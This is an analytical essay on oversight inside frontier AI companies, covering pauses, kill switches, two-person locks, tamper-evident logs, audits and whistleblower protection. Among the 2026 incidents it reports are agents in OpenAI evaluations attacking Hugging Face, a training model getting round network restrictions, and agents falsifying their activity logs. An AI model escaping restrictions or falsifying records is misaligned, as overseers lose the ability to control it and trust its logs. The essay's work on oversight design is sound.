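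| 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Work resumed as each environment met the new standard |
| August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Autumn | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI still held the model back in November |

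The first episode comes from Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the pause on Astra. IT之家 reported that the September halt lasted 11 days, after a model in training had got round the network restrictions.

The new security standards that accompanied these pauses caused significant costs and delays to research, and the additional monitoring uses about 20% more computing power on the work it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company accepted these burdens, which suggests that it did not care only about speed.

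It is much harder to say who ordered the pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures as the company's response to the break-in and the evidence about Astra. The Safety and Security Committee's known interventions are the earlier delays that Kolter testified about. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation of the break-in, which is a different task from deciding to stop. The executives may well have ordered the pauses themselves, as their own framework allows. If so, the pauses show that the people in charge of a project will sometimes stop it after something has gone wrong, but not that anyone else could have made them stop.

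The events before the break-in are less encouraging. Not For Private Gain recounts from OpenAI's own disclosures that on 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity by agents traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The staff may not have understood what the agents were doing, so this was not necessarily concealment or recklessness, but somebody did consider whether to stop and decided against it. Nobody has said whether the board's committee heard about any of this at the time.

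OpenAI has since made it easier to stop when in doubt. Its monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, the default under uncertainty was to continue. The research team may be reluctant to interrupt its own work, but the time limit gives it less opportunity to argue against a pause.

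A system called Control Room then carries out the order. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces any output, so a stopped task produces nothing more after 35 seconds at most. The model that monitors a training run can also trigger a stop. Because the shutdown itself is fast, most of the delay comes before the order. The agents took over 17,000 actions during their weekend attack, or roughly 350 an hour if it lasted two full days. At that rate, they could take about 350 more in the hour that the two time limits allow.

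OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that the company will give up something valuable for safety. It had planned to release the model in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported that it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI acted on a bad test result before any customer had the model, which is how an approval chain is supposed to work. If the Safety and Security Committee refused consent, this would be the first time it is known to have blocked a major release outright. If the chief executive decided and told the committee afterwards, the committee's power to stop a release he wants remains untested.

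## Which locks, records and audits make hidden decisions difficult?

Even when a rule reserves a release for the safety board, an engineer can still release the model without the board's consent. A company can prevent this with a lock that blocks the release until the right people agree. It can also keep records and audit them to find out afterwards whether a team acted without consent. Nuclear forces and banks have relied on such measures for decades.

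### Two keys and a code

The American military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. To launch a land-based missile, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both. This prevents a single officer who is deranged, mistaken or bribed from launching a missile, but it doesn't protect against two officers who agree with each other.

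Coded locks called permissive action links prevent a crew from arming a nuclear weapon on its own, even if every member agrees, because the crew needs a code from someone outside it. The United States began fitting these locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, partly because it worried that troops there might use the weapons without the president's permission.

A lock also depends on who sets its code, because they can choose one that stops nobody. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force has denied that it ever used such a code.

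An AI company faces the same choice about who holds the second key. If two engineers on the same project hold the keys, the lock stops a single rogue engineer but not the project team. The oversight body has to hold one of the keys to stop the team.

### The trader who settled his own trades

Banks divide the work of making a payment in a similar way. The employee who enters it can't approve it, and the one who approves it doesn't handle the money. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that this protects against honest mistakes as well as theft, because people seldom notice their own errors.

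Barings, a British merchant bank, let Nick Leeson run both its futures trading in Singapore and the back office that recorded and settled the trades. He hid his losses in an error account numbered 88888. In the summer of 1994 the bank's internal auditors warned that he had too much power and recommended separating the two jobs, but he kept control of both. The hidden losses grew from about £208 million at the end of that year to £827 million by the end of February 1995, when the bank collapsed.

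The auditors had identified the weakness before most of the money was lost, but managers did not act on their warning to separate the two jobs. Leeson controlled the records in Singapore, but the bank's headquarters in London had its own record of the hundreds of millions of pounds it sent there to support the trading. Headquarters did not properly match those payments to clients' positions.

### Locks on AI models

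In July 2023 Anthropic proposed that nobody at an AI company should have permanent access to its most critical systems. Employees would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company now applies this to model weights. Anyone who needs the weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, explain why they need them, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically.

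OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the controls on unreleased weights, but it doesn't specify how many people must approve or whether any of them work outside the project team.

Both companies present these controls mainly as protection against theft. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who already have such access or can request it. Engineers who run a model and might want to bypass its safety board would often be in the excluded group. The lock would still require them to find a second person, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it would stop them.

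A related control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them out takes more than 11 days. That gives somebody time to notice and block the transfer. Anthropic called its limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them.

The same documents describe joint approval for access to weights, but not for using large amounts of computing power or switching off safeguards. The companies may have such rules without publishing them. Anthropic, for example, omits some details from its public safety roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but shares the full version with its board and all full-time employees.

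A lock on computing power would be fairly simple in principle. The software that assigns chips to jobs would block any job above a set size until two people, at least one from outside the project team, had approved it. It would also have to count related jobs together, so that a team could not avoid the limit by splitting a large job into smaller ones. A model already needs permission from OpenAI's Control Room before it can produce output, which suggests that such a lock is technically feasible.

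Requiring two people to approve switching off safeguards could have helped in the 2026 tests in which models attacked other companies. The second person would confirm that the test environment had no internet connection before the safeguards were switched off, and each approval would cover one test for a fixed time. Anthropic's test environment stayed online despite an instruction to disable access, so a lock that checks the connection automatically would be safer than one that relies on an engineer ticking a box.

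### Logs that reveal changes

A log records who did what and when. It is tamper-evident if nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace. One common method gives each entry a fingerprint, a number calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

Suppose the rule is to multiply the previous fingerprint by 3 and add the new entry. The entries 4, 7 and 2 then produce the fingerprints 4, 19 and 59. If somebody later changes the 7 to a 1, the fingerprints become 4, 13 and 41. A safety board that wrote down 59 will know that the log has changed. With this toy rule, somebody could easily find different entries that also produce 59, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with the calculations that real systems use.

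The board has to keep its own copy of the latest fingerprint, because an administrator who controlled both the log and every copy of the fingerprints could rewrite the history without leaving a mismatch, much as Leeson could with his accounts. For the same reason, the people whose actions a log records shouldn't run it. Rosenbacke and colleagues extend this to AI agents, after agents in OpenAI's evaluations falsified their activity logs in July 2026. They recommend that only the system watching an agent write the record.

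Even a perfect log contains only what people or systems enter in it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was still improving its ability to collect and monitor security logs, and was reducing the number of people and systems with standing access. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by employees and models. It calls this goal "eyes on everything" and has not reported achieving it.

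Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. Such a check could help a safety board discover that a team was running a different version of a model from the one the board had approved.

### A register of decisions

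A log might show that an engineer started a training run at 2 a.m. without showing why, or who had objected. A decision register records those things. In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies write an entry before they act on any consequential decision. It would state

- the source of the evidence
- any objections that people raised in advance, with their names
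- the name of the person who made the decision
- whether there was still a way to halt or reverse the step
- the outcome (added later).

A named person would own each decision, and its entry in the record would show any warning that person overrode. An outside supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary without the names of the people who challenged decisions. Each AI agent would also have an entry, with an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date.

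If the team whose model failed its seventh safety test had kept a register, the engineer who supplied the evidence could have omitted that test only under her own name, and a reviewer's question about it would have been on file before the release. She could still have lied, but she couldn't easily have claimed later that somebody else was responsible for the evidence.

Recording the challenge beforehand matters because an objection logged after the decision couldn't have changed it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to show that somebody has used the power to stop a system or tested that power under independent observation, or else to admit that neither has happened. A high number of stops could mean that supervisors are alert or that earlier controls are weak, so they don't treat it as a good score. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

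The proposal also includes publishing two durations for each new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release. The second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose contents the team fixed in advance.

Suppose a company finishes a model every four months and its only review team needs five months for each. The models are ready in months 4, 8, 12 and 16, and the reviews end in months 9, 14, 19 and 24. The delay grows from five months to eight, and the team has reviewed only two models when the fourth is ready. A second team would keep the delay at five months, so a review that takes longer than training isn't dangerous in itself. The danger comes from building on models whose problems nobody has yet understood, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt. They want each company to publish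 in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

No trial results support the proposal. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, from football referees to bank capital rules, but they present these as illustrations, not as evidence that the measures would work for AI, and they acknowledge that theory doesn't establish this either. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a named owner may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge owners by how they decided, even if the result was bad.

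### Auditors who report to the board

Somebody has to compare the register with what teams did. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this work to auditors inside the company. The chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan. The auditors would stay separate from the product and safety teams, and nobody would audit a control they had recently helped design.

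Their scope would have three layers.

| Layer | What the auditors would check | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests detect dangerous abilities and safeguards block harmful outputs | Results go out of date quickly |
| Systems | Whether access locks, logs, monitoring and incident response work | Can't tell how dangerous the model is |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide, with the right information | Good procedures can hide technical failures |

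The credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling security risks, but it failed to fix a known flaw that attackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who had read only the policies could have concluded that Equifax was managing those risks properly.

Gomez and colleagues want auditors to have access to organisation charts and policies, detailed procedures, evidence of how people work in practice, and technical material such as logs and test results. Without interviews and incident records, auditors can confirm that a control exists but not that anybody follows it. Technical access is the most dangerous to grant, because a leak of model weights could cause a catastrophe. Companies can limit this access to secure rooms and monitored sessions. If a company still refuses, the auditors should state that they can offer only limited assurance.

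A company could employ all its auditors or hire an outside firm. Employees know the company well and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt that they can audit their own company impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues consider a mixture the most flexible option, with a permanent chief auditor who brings in specialists.

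Deciding when to audit is harder. Other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They suggest that an unexpected event, such as a deployment without the required safety sign-off, should trigger an extra review lasting six to eight weeks. They also suggest continuous automated checks where practical. More frequent audits would take engineers and safety staff away from their work.

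This is a design study, and it doesn't report results from any AI company using the arrangement. Internal audit is long established in banks and other large companies, which is some reason to expect it to help. But Barings had internal auditors and still collapsed from losses that one of its traders had hidden.

### What a sample misses

Auditors can't examine everything. If they sample 10% of decisions at random and recognise half of the hidden ones they sample, each hidden decision has a 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% chance of discovery. The chance that ten hidden decisions all go undiscovered is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

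| Share sampled | Share recognised | One hidden decision escapes | All ten escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 95% | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 90% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% |

Recognising twice as many hidden decisions helps as much as doubling the sample, and it may be cheaper if the auditors only need better access. But these figures apply only if the hidden decisions are among the records that the auditors sample. A team that bypasses the board may never make an entry in the register. The auditors should also sample records that the team doesn't control, such as the computing bill, and check each item for a matching approval. Barings could have checked its payments to Singapore this way.

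A clean audit is weak evidence unless the auditors know how often they recognise a problem. Anthropic checked a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later repeat also flagged nothing. Stopping the routine checks may be a sensible use of staff time, but planting some known violations and counting how many the check caught would show how much the clean results mean.

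Audits deter repeated concealment better than a single instance. In the earlier model, the team hid a decision if the chance of detection was below 28%, so a 5% chance wouldn't deter it from hiding one. But if each hidden decision has a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of at least one discovery passes 28% with the seventh, so a team that expects to hide seven or more has a reason not to start. This works only if one discovery leads the auditors to reopen the other decisions and the team is penalised for each one it hid.

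A team that wants to publish a model's weights needs to evade oversight only once. Even an audit that always discovers the publication within days can't recover the copies strangers have already made. The organisation can punish the team, but a team that expects great wealth or believes it is saving lives may accept the punishment. An irreversible step like this therefore needs a lock. Audits still help beforehand, by checking that the lock works and that the right people hold the keys.

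### Overrides, friendly approvers and delay

Most locks need an emergency override. If a server fails at 3 a.m. while the second approver is asleep, an engineer may have to act alone to restore a service that hospitals use. The override should expire automatically, exclude irreversible steps, immediately alert people outside the team and lead to a review the next day. Companies also have to count how often people use it, because an override needed every week has become the normal procedure. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions to its security controls and the ways people bypass them.

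Two people can also collude. Suppose 5% of employees would approve an improper request from a colleague. If the system picks the approver at random, an improper request has a 5% chance of approval. If the requester can choose among 20 colleagues and knows who would agree, the chance rises to 64%, because only one of the 20 has to be willing. The system should therefore choose the approver, preferably from a group whose pay and promotion don't depend on the project.

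Habit is probably a more common problem than collusion. If an approver handles 30 requests each working day and one in a thousand is improper, she will see an improper one about every seven weeks. By then she may be approving requests without reading them. The company could reduce the number of people who need access, so that she has fewer requests to read. It could also occasionally plant an improper request and tell her afterwards whether she caught it, which would give her the feedback that overseers of rare events usually lack.

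These controls take time. If employees make 200 requests a day and a second person spends three minutes on each, approvals take ten hours of work a day, not counting the time people spend waiting. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Anthropic has since built prototypes of isolated research systems, largely to measure how much they would reduce productivity.

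Pressure for speed can also lead an organisation to act before it has finished checking. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety targets, says that the Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit is complete. The company had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within a "reasonable period", and its published risk reports were to examine these decisions. Anthropic retired the goal in October 2026, but that doesn't show whether the practice changed. The arrangement is open and involves an officer's consent, so it isn't concealment. The company can also usually withdraw a model from its own staff, but a model with internet access could do irreversible harm before the audit ends. If access expired automatically at a fixed deadline unless the officer renewed it, the temporary permission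 would not become permanent by default.

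## What protects the person who says no?

Locks and audits cover only the steps their designers thought of. Overseers learn about the rest mainly from people who work on the project, and even a regulator with legal powers may struggle to find it out without their help. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested that allegation. An employee who had attended the relevant meetings could tell the state which documents to ask for.

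Several people usually know about a hidden decision, because it takes several people to train, test and release a model. Suppose five people know about a failed test and each has a 5% chance of telling the board. The chance that at least one of them does is 23%. In the earlier example, the team hid the test if the chance of detection was below 28%, so it would hide this one. If better protection raised each person's chance of speaking to 10%, the combined chance would rise to 41% and the team would do better to ask for approval. However, the team could reduce that to 19% by letting only two people know about the test.

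### The employee's choice

An employee who finds out about the failed test has to weigh the good a report might do against the harm it might bring her. Let h be the chance that her report changes the decision, G the value she places on changing it, r the chance of retaliation and C the harm that retaliation would do her. She reports if hG > rC. With G = 10, C = 20 and r = 0.3, she needs a more than 60% chance of changing the decision. If the law halves the risk of retaliation, anything above 30% is enough. A board that acts on warnings can therefore encourage reports as much as a law that protects jobs.

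Employees who raise concerns may well go unheeded. According to a letter to OpenAI from members of Congress, two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The evidence is indirect, because the letter, described in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relied on the New York Times.

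The employee has also promised to keep the company's secrets. Breaking that promise may expose her to a lawsuit, and she may think it wrong even if nobody finds out. Most of this difficulty disappears if there is someone the law allows her to tell.

Anonymity lowers r, but much less when few people know the fact. A manager can hardly guess which of 200 engineers sent a report, but if only two could have sent it, both are obvious suspects. Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, suggest that the overseer sometimes investigate even when nobody has reported anything. Suppose an insider reports one decision in ten, and the board investigates all of those and a random 20% of the rest. Only 36% of investigations then begin with a report, so an investigation no longer proves that somebody reported the decision.

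Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* cites a Washington Post report that the 2024 investigation into Sam Altman's conduct gave employees no way to share information confidentially.

### Pilots, car workers, astronauts and reactors

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA. The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead.

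NASA removes the names from reports before anyone else sees them. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. Aviation workers have sent in about two million reports, which is good evidence that people will admit mistakes under these conditions, though we can't tell from that number how many accidents the system has prevented. The system also suits an industry in which thousands of people do similar jobs. Removing the name from a report about one unreleased AI model might not hide who wrote it.

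Toyota's cord protects workers by making objections routine. Pulling it summons a team leader, so the worker is asking for help rather than accusing anyone. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed GM factory in Fremont, California, with mostly the same workers. Quality rose sharply, and absenteeism fell from over 20% to a few per cent. But Toyota's managers also changed the training and the jobs and promised to avoid layoffs, so the cord doesn't explain all of the improvement. The promise to avoid layoffs probably made workers more willing to pull the cord.

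After the Columbia accident, NASA adopted a formal procedure for dissent. An engineer who disagrees with a decision can put her objection on record and still support the decision, or she can appeal. In an appeal, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons. The dispute then goes to the next level of management and, if necessary, to NASA's administrator.

In June 2006 NASA's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely. That doesn't prove Griffin was right, but he knew about the objection when he decided, unlike the equivalent officials before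 the Challenger launch in 1986.

American nuclear workers have had legal protection since 1978. The law now requires an employee to show that raising a safety concern contributed to her dismissal. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The second step matters because an employer can nearly always find some fault in a critic's record.

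The law did not prevent serious trouble at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut. George Galatis, an engineer, complained in 1992 that the plant was moving more hot fuel from one reactor into its storage pool than the licence allowed. He later said the company had harassed him. In 1996, with all three reactors shut down, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the owner to hire outsiders to oversee its treatment of employees who raised concerns. The regulator also controlled when the reactors could restart, which gave the company a much stronger reason to improve than a lawsuit from one engineer would have.

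### Does protection or reward increase reporting?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that the company did not reveal itself, a larger share than auditors did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

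Rewards seemed to make a large difference. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. The Act often applies in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues did not find a similar increase in the share exposed by employees after Congress strengthened job protection in 2002, though they had only a few years of data.

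This is a comparison of industries, not an experiment, and healthcare differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Fraud against the government may be easier for a nurse or a bookkeeper to recognise. The sample also includes only exposed frauds. Still, such differences are unlikely to explain the entire gap of 27 percentage points. Copying the reward for AI would be difficult, because preventing a catastrophe recovers no money to share with the person who reported the risk. Staff who report could instead receive a fixed payment funded by fines, but this might encourage them to report trivial breaches.

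### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing employees' shares at risk unless they promised never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

After the press reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from the promise. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers to take back such shares. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. The threat of losing shares can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

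In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked for an anonymous way to reach a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that anonymous OpenAI employees also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that five senators asked Altman about the company's agreements.

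OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and says that staff may go to government agencies. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned him, and promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are useful, but the company that makes them usually also decides whether it has kept them.

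### What the law protects

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond to a danger |
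| To whom | The Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Federal officials, Congress or a superior |

SB 53 covers dangers that break no law, which addresses the main complaint in the open letter, but it protects few people. An engineer who assesses biological risks could report the failed test to the Attorney General. A colleague who maintains the computers and sees the same result would probably have to rely on California's general law, which protects only people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those the report accuses. SB 53 uses the same two-step test of retaliation as the nuclear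 law.

The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent. Once an employee shows that she reported a breach and then suffered harm, her employer has to prove that the harm was unconnected to the report. The EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports and can reply to them, but European employment law offers little protection to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

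Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending that November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what Congress's work on AI will look like.

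None of the American rules protects an employee who consults a private safety organisation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy group LawAI, said he knew of no law that did, and that there probably shouldn't be one. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him on three dismissals that made this gap important.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak was METR's technical contact for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which Balesni also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

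A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the most detailed account of what led to this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people and software monitor it. During the summer, Balesni and others campaigned for companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni said OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own draft. METR hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs of the break-in, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

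On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Balesni said its security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the chats with Greenblatt were set to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information or any reporter.

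| Employee | Reason the employee reports hearing | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked IT to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

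Korbak said that OpenAI put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They deny leaking to The Information and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also write that nobody had asked them about a rumour involving a board-level memo. They urge OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to admit outside assessors.

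OpenAI replied the next day in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had committed a significant breach of trust that went beyond what their letter discussed. It denied dismissing them for raising concerns. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the problem was wider than their work with an outside evaluator.

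OpenAI later told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox. That is hard to reconcile with the reason she says she was given, unless the company objected to something she did with the emails. On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. By early December no court or regulator had publicly settled the dispute.

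The evidence doesn't establish retaliation or a leak. The timing of the firings and the vague, spoken reasons given for them support the case for retaliation, since the employees had been pressing for more outside scrutiny. Deleted messages only weakly support the company's suspicion, because careful people delete messages for security as well as secrecy. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni himself said part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation".

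OpenAI had faced similar accusations before. In April 2024 it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also said the company had reprimanded him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and had told him he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent it, according to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said his concerns did not lead to his departure. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such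 a dismissal was retaliation.

### Keeping secrets while consulting outsiders

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy. A leaked design could help a competitor. If the design makes models both more powerful and harder to monitor, a leak could also start the race that Balesni wanted to prevent. But outside assessors need employees to tell them where to look. Wang said she worried that staff would now be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on.

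Companies can set different limits on what employees may share with outside assessors. When Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's in October 2026, it told its own employees to share information with them except in listed categories, including model architectures. Employees can check the list to see what they may share, but it excludes architecture, which may be what makes a model hard to monitor. Anthropic could let assessors measure how much of a model's reasoning is readable without showing them the architecture, or show the architecture to one or two assessors under stricter conditions.

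By contrast, OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four outside assessors, lets Apollo discuss confidential matters only with employees OpenAI has authorised, and formal conversations go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Even so, an employee worried about her manager would have to identify herself to the company before she could discuss the matter with Apollo in any depth.

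Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Requiring confirmation is a sensible protection against rumours, and the right to report a refusal makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a finding.

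An employee who raises doubts in disappearing messages loses the evidence that could clear her along with the evidence that could convict her. If she raises them in a company Slack channel, managers can read them all. A better channel would keep a permanent record controlled by the board's safety committee, which would open it only if a dispute arose.

The committee could also review any dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect, though the company could still suspend her access to secrets immediately. Executives would have to state in writing what information she mishandled, when, and which rule she broke, and she would have a chance to reply. OpenAI could have given the committee these details without disclosing them to the public or its competitors. The review would delay a dismissal by perhaps a week, and the committee might still reach the wrong decision if it depends on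 executives for its information.

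## Who outside the company can check or refuse?

A safety committee that reviews dismissals is still part of the company and depends on its executives for information and usually for staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within days because the employees, the investors and Microsoft all wanted him back. Committees and voting rules work when at least some people inside the company disagree. When nearly everybody there stands to gain from a release, the company is in the same position towards the public as a project team is towards its overseers, and the oversight body has to come from outside.

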